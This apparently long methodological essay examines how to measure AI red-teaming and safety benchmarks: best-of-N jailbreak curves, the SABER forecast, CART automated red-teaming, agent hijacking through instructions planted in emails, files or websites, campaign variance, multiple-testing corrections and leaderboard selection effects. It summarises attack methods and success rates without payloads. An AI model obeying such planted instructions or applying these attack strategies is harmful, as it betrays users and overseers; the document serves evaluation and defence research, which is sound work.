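| One goal in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these systems. For a single goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, *N*. In the middle row, the average of this chance over all goals shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of *N*, because once attempts have succeeded on the easy goals, most of the remaining failures are on hard ones.

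This also explains why, in the Llama 2 experiments, making the model's responses more random greatly raised the success rate for 49 attempts but hardly changed the rate for one attempt, which stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed and moved others from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but a small chance on each attempt becomes a much larger chance over 49 attempts.

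*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested AI agents against hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or website that the agent reads. Over five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. So some of the attacks must have hardly ever worked, however often CAISI repeated them.

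### SABER

Trying every goal a thousand times is expensive. SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecasts the result from a smaller number of attempts:

1. The evaluator makes *n* attempts at each goal, such as 100, and counts the successes.
2. She assumes that the success probabilities of different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. She finds the values that make the observed counts most likely. A small α means that many goals are nearly impossible.
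3. She takes the share of goals still unmet after *n* attempts and multiplies it by (*n*/*N*)^α to forecast the share still unmet after *N*.

The middle row of the table comes from a beta distribution with α = 0.5. After 100 attempts, 20% of goals are unmet. Increasing the attempts tenfold multiplies this share by 0.1^0.5, or 0.32, leaving about 6%. The unmet share therefore falls more slowly when α is small, although one passage in the paper has this reversed.

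Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They combined three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two scorers, and made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curves. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler forecast, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assigns zero chance of success to any request with no successes in 100 attempts.

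The average error makes SABER look somewhat better than it is, because the true rate was above 98% in five of the 12 combinations, which left little room for a forecast to be too low. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low. In the worst case, SABER predicted that 17% of requests would still be unmet after 1,000 attempts, but only 11% were. The beta distribution passed the team's test of fit in nine combinations.

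The curves also showed that which attack is stronger can depend on the number of attempts. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the text of a request worked less well than adding text written by a trained model. By 15 attempts the random method had overtaken the other, and by 1,000 it led by 93% to 75%, according to one of the scorers.

SABER's assumptions limit where it applies. It treats attempts at the same goal as independent, each with the same chance of success. This suits a program that sends random variants in parallel, but an adaptive searcher learns from refusals, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. A beta distribution also gives every goal some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues offer a version with a fixed share of unbreakable goals, but after 100 failed attempts an evaluator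 can't tell an unbreakable goal from one with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt.

The tests also can't detect scoring errors, because the same scorer produced both the forecast and the results used to check it. If the scorer wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless responses, then after 1,000 attempts per goal it would record a success on about 63% of the goals for which every response was harmless. An evaluator who reports success at large *N* should have people check the first apparent success for each goal.

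### How much the searcher changes the rate

CART, an automated red-teaming system from Microsoft Research, uses one language model to write tests and another to score the responses. It then directs more tests at the kinds of risk where it has found failures. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with all 49 combinations of seven writers and seven scorers. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, compared with 0% to 5.5% when they replayed a fixed set of prompts without a writer. The table shows some of these results for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5.

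| Writer of the tests | Claude scores | Gemini scores | GPT scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.3% | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| Gemini | 8.1% | 22.0% | 11.4% |
| GPT | 27.7% | 77.0% | 51.0% |
| None (fixed prompts) | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Across the experiment, the choice of writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of scorer for 5.6%. The rest came from particular writer-scorer pairings or from chance, and Zhang and colleagues can't separate these two sources because they ran each combination once. The scorer matters more when the writer is strong, as the GPT row shows. The scorer's verdicts also steer the search, so two scorers in the same row judge different tests. The three scorers agree on the fixed prompts, but those prompts produced very few failures on which they could disagree.

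The experiment shows that CART's search found many failures that the fixed prompts missed, and that a "failure rate for Kimi" means little unless the report names the search procedure. However, the gap between CART's results and those of the fixed prompts doesn't measure how much fixed prompts understate the danger, because CART concentrates its tests where it has already found failures.

CAISI ran a cleaner comparison on an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks against this model on a random subset of user tasks, then tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

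Adaptation doesn't always make this much difference. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests agents connected to business software, attacks that adapted to the target succeeded 8.3 percentage points more often than static ones. Attackers had five attempts at each scenario, and 64.8% of successes came on the first. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes 158 trials against Claude Sonnet 4 in which a program escalated the attack whenever the model resisted. None succeeded, and neither did any of the fixed attacks. The researchers rightly left the escalating trials out of their headline rate because an escalating attack is a different measuring instrument.

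Comparing human attackers with programs is harder. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that entrants to open competitions range from experts to people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so an average over entrants can make human attackers look weak. Programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so the number of attempts before the first success is also a poor way to compare them. Time or money spent would be a better measure.

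Human red-teamers also adjust their effort to the model. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), paid red-teamers refined their attacks on three versions of a system. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against a version with extra training, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked that version's outputs. They made more attempts per task against the two better-defended versions, so the difference in success rates would probably have been larger at equal effort. Reports should therefore give both the success rate per task and the number of attempts, as *IH-Challenge* does.

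When the search budget is very large, the common measure of whether any attack succeeded can become useless for comparing models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

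### Repeating the whole campaign

A campaign is one complete run of an adaptive search. Two campaigns by the same searcher can end very differently, because an early lucky find affects the rest of the search. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) ran two versions of an automated search against GPT-4o-mini, each with the same five random seeds. One version averaged 1.8 findings per run and the other 4.6. But 16 of the second version's 23 findings came from one seed, and its runs with the other four seeds averaged 1.75. Someone who had used only that one seed would have concluded that the second version was far better. The findings were also unverified alerts, and 70% to 90% of such alerts across the study were false.

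Results can vary widely even when the target never changes. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attempts by language models to break into one deliberately vulnerable server. The target was ordinary software, so the result is only an analogy for AI red-teaming. One attacking model fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and another in 56%, so a single run by the weaker attacker would have had a 44% chance of falling short.

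Search campaigns are independent only if they share no notes, archives of successful prompts or memory inside the attacking program. Restarting with a new random seed or operator does not ensure this. The model under test must also stay the same across campaigns. The evaluator should fix the budget and success rule for every campaign beforehand and report every campaign, including those that found no failures.

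Suppose five campaigns each develop an attack and measure it on 200 fresh requests. The success rates are 12%, 15%, 18%, 31% and 44%, averaging 24%. If the evaluator pools the 1,000 requests, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 27%, but this treats the five attacks as if they were one. If the success rates differed only because of which requests were chosen, their standard deviation would be about 3 percentage points. The observed standard deviation is 13. An interval based on the five campaign averages runs from about 7% to 41%, which is a much better guide to what a sixth campaign might find. Running more campaigns would narrow this interval, while adding requests to each campaign would barely change it.

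If the evaluator only wants to know how often a campaign finds at least one failure, each campaign counts as one trial. If 14 of 20 campaigns find one, the estimated rate is 70%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%, whether each campaign made 50 attempts or 5,000.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) shows how to handle a more complicated design, with three attacking models, several independent searches by each, and a shared set of 60 test items per task. The researchers simulated 10,000 reruns, each time randomly redrawing the test items and the searches within each attacker's group, then recalculating the results. The resulting intervals account for variation across searches and test items but not for how results might differ with a fourth attacker, as the paper acknowledges. Running more searches with the same three attackers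 would not remove this limitation.

One long campaign cannot replace several separate ones. In one part of the CART study, Zhang and colleagues tracked the cumulative failure rate of seven runs as they grew to 285 tests. Over the last 60 tests, each run's rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Each search had settled into a pattern, but a restarted search might settle into a different one. The researchers recommend a follow-up study with preregistered budgets, paired seeds and proper intervals.

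### Attackers who do not exist yet

One objection is that a rate tied to one searcher is a poor guide to what stronger future attackers will achieve. CAISI's result supports this objection. The 11% was a fair measurement of the best existing attack, but a few skilled people then raised the success rate to 81%. A developer who had used the 11% to decide on safeguards would have been badly misled, however narrow its confidence interval.

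Evaluators can report curves instead of a single success rate. They run several searchers of different strength, from plain repetition to an expert team, and plot each one's success rate against its budget. If the stronger searchers do barely better than the weak ones, the developer has some reason to expect that an even stronger one would also add little. If success rises steeply with searcher strength, the developer can expect a stronger searcher to exceed the current best rate.

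This is clearly more informative than one number, but the two axes aren't equally solid. Budget has a natural unit, and SABER offers a tested way to extrapolate along it for independent attempts. Searcher strength has no such unit. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes borrowing one from educational testing, where a single scale can hold both the ability of students and the difficulty of questions. The chance that a model resists an attack would be

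1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's robustness, *b* is the attack's strength, and *a* is how sharply the attack separates robust models from weak ones. Researchers would estimate these by trying many attacks on many models. The red-teaming competition gives this idea some support, since attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A single scale would still miss an attack that exploits a weakness peculiar to one model, and it can't predict when someone will invent a new kind of attack.

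A forecasting experiment could test how well the curves predict the success of future searchers. Researchers would download a set of open-weight models, so that nobody else could alter their copies, and run repeated campaigns with searchers of several strengths. They would then record forecasts, with 95% intervals, of how well searchers built during the following year would do at stated budgets. A year later, they would run the new searchers on the same models and goals, with people checking the scorer. The forecasts should be more accurate than assuming that the best current success rate will stay the same, and the intervals should contain about 95% of the new results. If the forecasts fail these tests, evaluators should present today's curves only as a record of what current attackers can do. A quicker version could use attacks published before some past date to forecast how well later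 attacks would do against the models of that time.

A buyer who just wants to know which of two models is safer needs only their ranking to stay the same when the searcher changes. The same experiment would show how often it does.

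## How far unrecorded choices distort benchmark results

Researchers disagree about how much unrecorded choices distort published results. Some think evaluators have so much freedom that readers should treat nearly every benchmark comparison as tentative until confirmed. Others point to benchmarks that still rank models correctly after years of reuse. The dispute is hard to settle because hardly anyone records every test. An evaluator who knows how many tests she ran can correct for that number with standard methods.

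### Correcting for a known number of tests

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 random cases in each of 20 harm categories to find which categories have a failure rate above 2%. She computes a p-value for each category, the probability of seeing at least as many failures as she did if the true rate were exactly 2%. At the usual 5% level, she would report any category with eight or more failures as above 2%. If the true rate were exactly 2% in all 20 categories, she would probably still report at least one, as in the earlier example of twenty tests.

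For 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, so a result needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to count as significant. Each test then has at most a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and these add up to at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm across all 20.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer categories. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The guarantee holds because when she reaches the first category that is actually within the limit, all the others within the limit come later in the list, so the divisor is at least the number of categories that could produce a false alarm.

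False-discovery control allows some false alarms but limits their average share among the categories named. In the usual version, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, an evaluator testing 20 categories ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *k* × 0.05/20. She finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then names that category and every category ranked before it. This keeps the average share of false alarms to at most 5% if the tests are independent, and under some kinds of positive correlation.

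| Category | Failures in 200 | p-value | Named by Bonferroni? | Named by Holm? | Named by false-discovery control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 0.00023 | Yes (limit 0.00250) | Yes (0.00250) | Yes (0.00250) |
| B | 12 | 0.00079 | Yes (0.00250) | Yes (0.00263) | Yes (0.00500) |
| C | 11 | 0.00253 | No (0.00250) | Yes (0.00278) | Yes (0.00750) |
| D | 10 | 0.00748 | No (0.00250) | No (0.00294) | Yes (0.01000) |
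| E | 9 | 0.02017 | No | No | No (0.01250) |
| F | 8 | 0.04933 | No | No | No (0.01500) |
| The other 14 | 7 or fewer | 0.109 or more | No | No | No |

Without a correction, the evaluator would name six categories. Bonferroni leaves two, Holm three and false-discovery control four. She will probably want Holm if each named category will delay a release. If she is only listing categories for closer testing, false-discovery control misses fewer real failures.

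### The claim decides the correction

The evaluator may only want to claim that at least one category exceeds 2%. One rejection is enough to support that claim, but any of the 20 tests could produce a false rejection, so she needs a correction. Any of the three corrections is valid here, because if no category exceeded the limit, every rejection would be false. Category A's rejection holds under all three, so she can make the claim.

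A developer who wants to claim that *every* category is acceptable needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose he wants to claim that all 20 failure rates are below 5%. For each category, he tests the hypothesis that the rate is 5% or more, and rejects it if he sees four or fewer failures in 200 cases. A category with a true rate of exactly 5% passes this test only 2.6% of the time, and one with a higher rate passes less often. If his claim is false, at least one category has a true rate of 5% or more, and he can make the claim only if that category passes. The chance that he makes a false claim is therefore at most 2.6%, whatever the results in the other 19 categories.

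A safe system often fails when it has to pass in all 20 categories. If its true failure rate is 1% in every category, it passes each one about 95% of the time but passes all 20 only 35% of the time, assuming independent results. More data reduces this problem. With 400 cases per category, the evaluator can allow 12 failures in each, and the same system passes all 20 more than 99% of the time.

Unrecorded choices can still ruin this claim, for example if he retests a category until it passes or quietly drops one that fails.

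### When nobody knows the count

A reader can use the Bonferroni correction to calculate how many tests a result could be corrected for and still be significant. Category A's result would remain significant after correction for up to 221 tests, but in Vaccaro's demonstration, described earlier, a single experiment had 2,430 defensible versions.

A log of completed tests doesn't include the analyses an evaluator would have run if the results had been different, so no count of tests can account for these "forking paths".

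Even a complete list of tests doesn't settle which tests should be corrected together. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) compared programs that classify time series, using published results on 108 datasets. The difference between two of the programs, DrCIF and InceptionTime, was not significant after Holm's correction. It became significant when they swapped a third program for a fourth, although the results for DrCIF and InceptionTime were unchanged. With the number of programs fixed, Holm's significance threshold for one pair is looser when more of the other pairs have smaller p-values. A researcher can therefore loosen the threshold by replacing a program that performs about as well as the others with one that performs clearly worse, even a weakened copy of the researcher's own method.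 Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend reporting each pair separately, in a form that doesn't depend on which other programs are included. This keeps the pairwise results stable but leaves readers to correct for the number of pairs.

Published benchmarks rarely give readers enough information to make such an allowance. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Agreement between reviewers was moderate on 46 papers that two people read, but reviewer error could not plausibly account for the gap between 16% and a majority. Many benchmarks also omit details of the experimental set-up. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) surveyed 672 programming benchmarks and found that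 24.6% documented the devices used.

A result reported without an interval may still be correct. To find out how wrong results can be, researchers have to vary the unrecorded choices and see what changes.

### Changing the scorer or the format

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to measure this distortion on safety benchmarks. It tested whether safety scores change when software, called a scaffold, splits a model's work into several steps. Six models were run on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which produced 60,112 scored responses.

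Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses and listed 29 choices that analysts could make differently, such as which model judges the answers and where to cut off long responses. Even two options for each choice would allow more than 500 million possible analyses. The study ran 18 versions that varied three of the choices and 384 exploratory versions that varied nine.

The largest effect, from a scaffold called map-reduce, hardly depended on the analysis. Map-reduce breaks a question into sub-questions, has the model answer them separately and then combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points, a drop that was statistically significant in all 18 main versions of the analysis and in 233 of the 256 exploratory versions that included this scaffold.

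The direction of a smaller effect depended on the analysis. In the main analysis, a scaffold that adds a second model call to criticise the first answer lowered safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the two-point margin that Gringras had registered as negligible. In 74.2% of the exploratory versions, the same scaffold significantly *improved* safety. A researcher could therefore have found an analysis to support the claim that the scaffold raises safety or the claim that it lowers safety.

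The choice of scorer mattered most. The plan called for a language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The two scorers agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Gringras compared them on five exploratory findings, and the phrase-matching program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them.

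| Finding | With phrase matching | With the registered judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's responses to borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Share of sub-questions that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Types of safety behaviour among models | Three distinct types | Distinct only in clear-cut cases |

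Four out of five probably overestimates how often changing the scorer overturns a finding. If Gringras first noticed these findings with the phrase-matching program, some stood out because of that program's errors. The registered judge is also an imperfect standard. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with it on 94.7% of the labels compared, but GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49) on a small sample from the same benchmark.

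The first version used the wrong scorer despite preregistration, but having a registered plan made the departure easy to identify and undo. The final paper lists nine departures from the plan and marks four as resolved. The plan also contained an error that following it strictly could not have fixed. The questions registered as a test of flattery actually tested factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras kept them as a control and added a proper flattery test in an addendum.

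In a further experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. On the flattery test, the models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scores fell from 85.4% in multiple-choice form to 76.2% in open-ended form. The formats also had different scorers, so it is unclear how much of each gap comes from the models' behaviour. Even so, a reader who sees only one of the figures wouldn't know that another format and scorer gave a different result.

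### How much room a benchmark designer has

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues had measured this kind of freedom in ordinary machine learning some years earlier, in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021). They took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive and varied which datasets to include, which of two accuracy measures to use, how to fill in missing results and how to combine results across datasets. This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 versions of the comparison.

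Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four more came second. Ten methods came last or next to last in some version. Nobody would try all 288 versions, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who makes the four choices one at a time and keeps whichever option most favours a chosen method. For eight methods, this procedure produced the best rank the method had in any version. Most methods needed no more than two changes.

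Some methods still tended to rank higher than others. A method that used only patients' clinical records came first or second in about half the versions, while others rarely did well. Many versions also used only eight to ten of the 18 datasets, which made their rankings noisier. The study measured how far a motivated researcher could push a result, but it can't show how often researchers do so.

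Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the general case for strictness, arguing that researchers present most empirical machine-learning work as confirming a hypothesis when they should call it exploratory. They cite follow-up studies in which older methods, once properly tuned, matched or beat their supposed successors. These examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the researchers who found them were looking for such cases. Herrmann and colleagues say that nobody knows how much published work would fail to replicate.

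### Choosing the best of many entrants

Distortion can arise even if no entrant does anything wrong. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a public contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single guesser has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right. Among 1,000 independent guessers, the chance that at least one does is 18%. The winner can expect to get only about 50% of the next 20 flips right, despite not having overfitted or peeked at the answers.

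The effect is much smaller on a large test. If 1,000 independent classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90% and each answers 3,000 questions, the best score will typically be about 91.7%. If the classifiers are similar, the best score will typically be even closer to 90%, because they tend to get lucky on the same questions. Choosing the best of many classifiers can therefore explain a narrow lead on a large benchmark, but not a wide one.

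The best-known dispute over unrecorded choices concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies tested many private variants and published only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

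How much this raised scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives two different figures, about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 points for 20. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends entirely on how different the variants are assumed to be. It estimated the selection effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes against the other model, compared with just under 52% for an 11-point lead.

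Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice on the real leaderboard under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. LMArena is right about the noise, but Singh and colleagues are also right that a company gains from it by publishing only the higher score.

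The intervals of roughly ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11 points. Publishing the better of two identical models would therefore add about six points to the published score on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 21. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error falls to around six points and the gain from 27 variants falls to about 13, which is close to LMArena's figure.

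Real variants differ in quality, though, and a company that releases a better one has not cheated. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, faults the simulation for mixing gains from real improvement with gains from picking a lucky score. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but measuring how much would require new votes.

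Singh and colleagues propose publishing every private score and limiting how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark their scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Fresh votes, like held-out cases, remove the part of a score that is due to luck, but readers can't learn from them how many variants the provider tried.

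### Benchmarks that survived reuse

By this reasoning, the most heavily reused benchmarks should be the most distorted. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are collections of labelled pictures used to train and test image classifiers. People had been tuning classifiers against the same test pictures for almost a decade. The paper built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as possible, then ran existing classifiers on them.

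Accuracy fell by around 10% on the new pictures, according to Møllersen and Holsbø's summary, but the classifiers stayed in almost exactly the same order. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. If years of reuse had produced much of the apparent progress, later classifiers should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old, because they had the most opportunity to exploit quirks of the old ones. The paper therefore attributes the drop to slightly harder pictures, not to overfitting.

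In Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, entrants can submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard, but a separate test set that they can't consult decides the final ranking. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Møllersen and Holsbø note that several of the study's analyses do indicate some overfitting.

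They also mention two explanations for the mild damage. One is that models resemble each other. Suppose two classifiers each get 80% of 1,000 pictures right. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If one is right and the other wrong on only 10% of the pictures, the standard error is 1.0 point. A lucky test set then raises both scores, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score. The other explanation is that many benchmarks have many possible labels. With a thousand labels, ruling out one wrong guess barely narrows down the right answer, so repeated submissions reveal less about the test.

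These results may not apply to language models, which have more ways to learn a test. A model trained on internet text may have been trained on the questions themselves. This is more likely when benchmarks reuse questions, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some of their items from earlier ones. Companies can also train on data that resembles the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment still illustrates a kind of overfitting that the 2019 picture tests were not designed to detect.

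### Why rankings can survive when levels shift

The two bodies of evidence look contradictory mainly because they concern different choices. People who used ImageNet shared one test set, one set of labels and one way of counting errors, so they could choose almost nothing except the classifier. In that respect, a fixed public benchmark works like a shared preregistered plan. Nießl and colleagues varied the datasets and the accuracy measure, and Gringras varied the scorer and the format. The reassuring results from fixed benchmarks are weak evidence about a safety evaluation in which the evaluator makes all of these choices.

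They also concern different quantities, scores and rankings. A distortion that affects every model by a similar amount changes the scores but not the ranking. In the picture tests, the ranking stayed the same when scores changed by around ten points.

Rankings stay the same only when the gaps between models are large compared with the distortion. On Chatbot Arena, four models ranked between two copies of the same model. On the flattery test, GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. Changing the format reversed the order of two of the ten pairs among the five models. It would therefore have changed a buyer's choice between the top two models, but not between the top and bottom ones.

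Safety decisions usually depend on a system's measured failure rate, which can be wrong even when systems are ranked correctly. Suppose two systems fail on 1.5% and 3% of inputs, and an evaluator's choices halve both measured rates. The safer system still ranks first, but its measured rate is 0.75%, so it passes a 1% limit that it should have failed.

On the bias benchmark in Gringras's format experiment, question format could determine whether a model meets a safety threshold. If a regulator required 95% safe answers, GPT-5.2 (90.0%) and Llama 4 Maverick (94.2%) would fail in multiple-choice form, but all five models would pass in open-ended form, with scores from 97.5% to 100%. The experiment used only 60 questions from this benchmark, so Llama's narrow miss means little, though GPT-5.2's 9.2-point difference between formats is harder to dismiss.

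Whether strict rules are justified therefore depends on how the result will be used. For a rough ranking of models that are far apart, on a benchmark with a fixed scorer and metric, the image studies suggest that full preregistration would add work for little benefit. For a claim that a failure rate is below a limit, the evaluator should at least fix the scorer, format and metric before seeing results, then measure the chosen set-up on fresh cases. This second recommendation rests on strong evidence of how far such choices can move a result, but weak evidence of how far they usually do.

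### What complete logs would show

Researchers need records of unpublished runs to measure how much unrecorded choices usually distort benchmark results. Evaluation software could automatically save every run, including abandoned ones, with its model version, prompt, tools, scorer, cases and result. AI agents already do much of the evaluation work through software, so keeping this log would take little extra effort.

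Researchers could take 100 published failure rates, each with a 95% upper bound, and remeasure each with the same set-up on a very large fresh sample from the same distribution. If unrecorded choices don't distort the results, the true rate should exceed the published bound in about five cases at most. Ten or more would be good evidence of distortion, since valid bounds would produce that many less than 3% of the time. If 15% of the bounds were too low, the study would find ten or more about 94% of the time.

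Fresh cases would not reveal a badly chosen scorer or format, because the repeat measurement would use the same one. To detect such choices, the researchers would rerun the abandoned versions in the log on the same fresh cases. If the published version usually gave a more favourable result than the abandoned ones, and people checking the outputs found no good reason to prefer it, the choice distorted the result. The researchers would also use the log to check whether teams that tried more versions published less accurate bounds. If they did not, that would be the best argument yet against strict rules.

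LMArena could run part of this test now, because it has votes for both private and public variants. It could compare each released model's scores from votes cast before and after release, provided the model did not change in between. The average drop would measure how much companies gained from luck. If LMArena also collected new votes on the variants companies discarded, it could measure how much companies gained by picking a better model.

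## What a search that finds no failure shows

Evaluators also disagree about whether an honest search that finds no failure is evidence of safety or only an absence of findings. This second disagreement would remain even if every team recorded all its choices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment and, in the same passage, warns that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

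### Why both sides have a point

The argument for counting null results is that, by the rules of probability, if finding a failure would raise an evaluator's concern, finding none must lower it, at least slightly. The size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to find a failure in an unsafe system. Someone who refuses to count null results at all can't distinguish a system that survived a thousand skilled attacks from one that nobody tested. Kaur adds that critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless have overcorrected, because a benchmark of modest size gives strong evidence about common failures.

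Sceptics reply that nobody knows how likely the search was to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a common type of memory bug. With a better agent program from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one.

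In much of this dispute, the two sides are discussing different claims. A benchmark can support a claim about how often a system fails on a stated distribution with stated elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart ask whether the system could do something dangerous under any elicitation, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Kaur agrees with them that a null result provides little evidence about that question. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse if they were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can measure how good a search is.

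### What a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur measures the strength of a null result by its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio near 1 means that the evaluator has learned almost nothing. For *n* independent cases without a failure, with failure rate *u* in an unsafe system and *a* in an acceptable one,

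likelihood ratio = [(1 − *u*)/(1 − *a*)]^*n*

Kaur sets *a* at half of *u*, because safety reports often claim that a new model halves the failure rate.

Suppose a failure rate of 1% is unsafe and 0.5% is acceptable. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the unsafe system has a 0.5% chance of showing no failures, and the acceptable one has a 7.4% chance. A result with no failures is about 14 times as likely from the acceptable system, so an evaluator who began with even odds should now think there is about a 7% chance that the system is unsafe. If the two failure rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the chances of seeing no failures are 59% and 77%, and the same evaluator should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 44%.

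The table gives the number of clean, independent prompts that Kaur calculates for several standards of evidence.

| Unsafe failure rate | Unsafe system passes less than 5% of the time | Odds of "unsafe" fall by half | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
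| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

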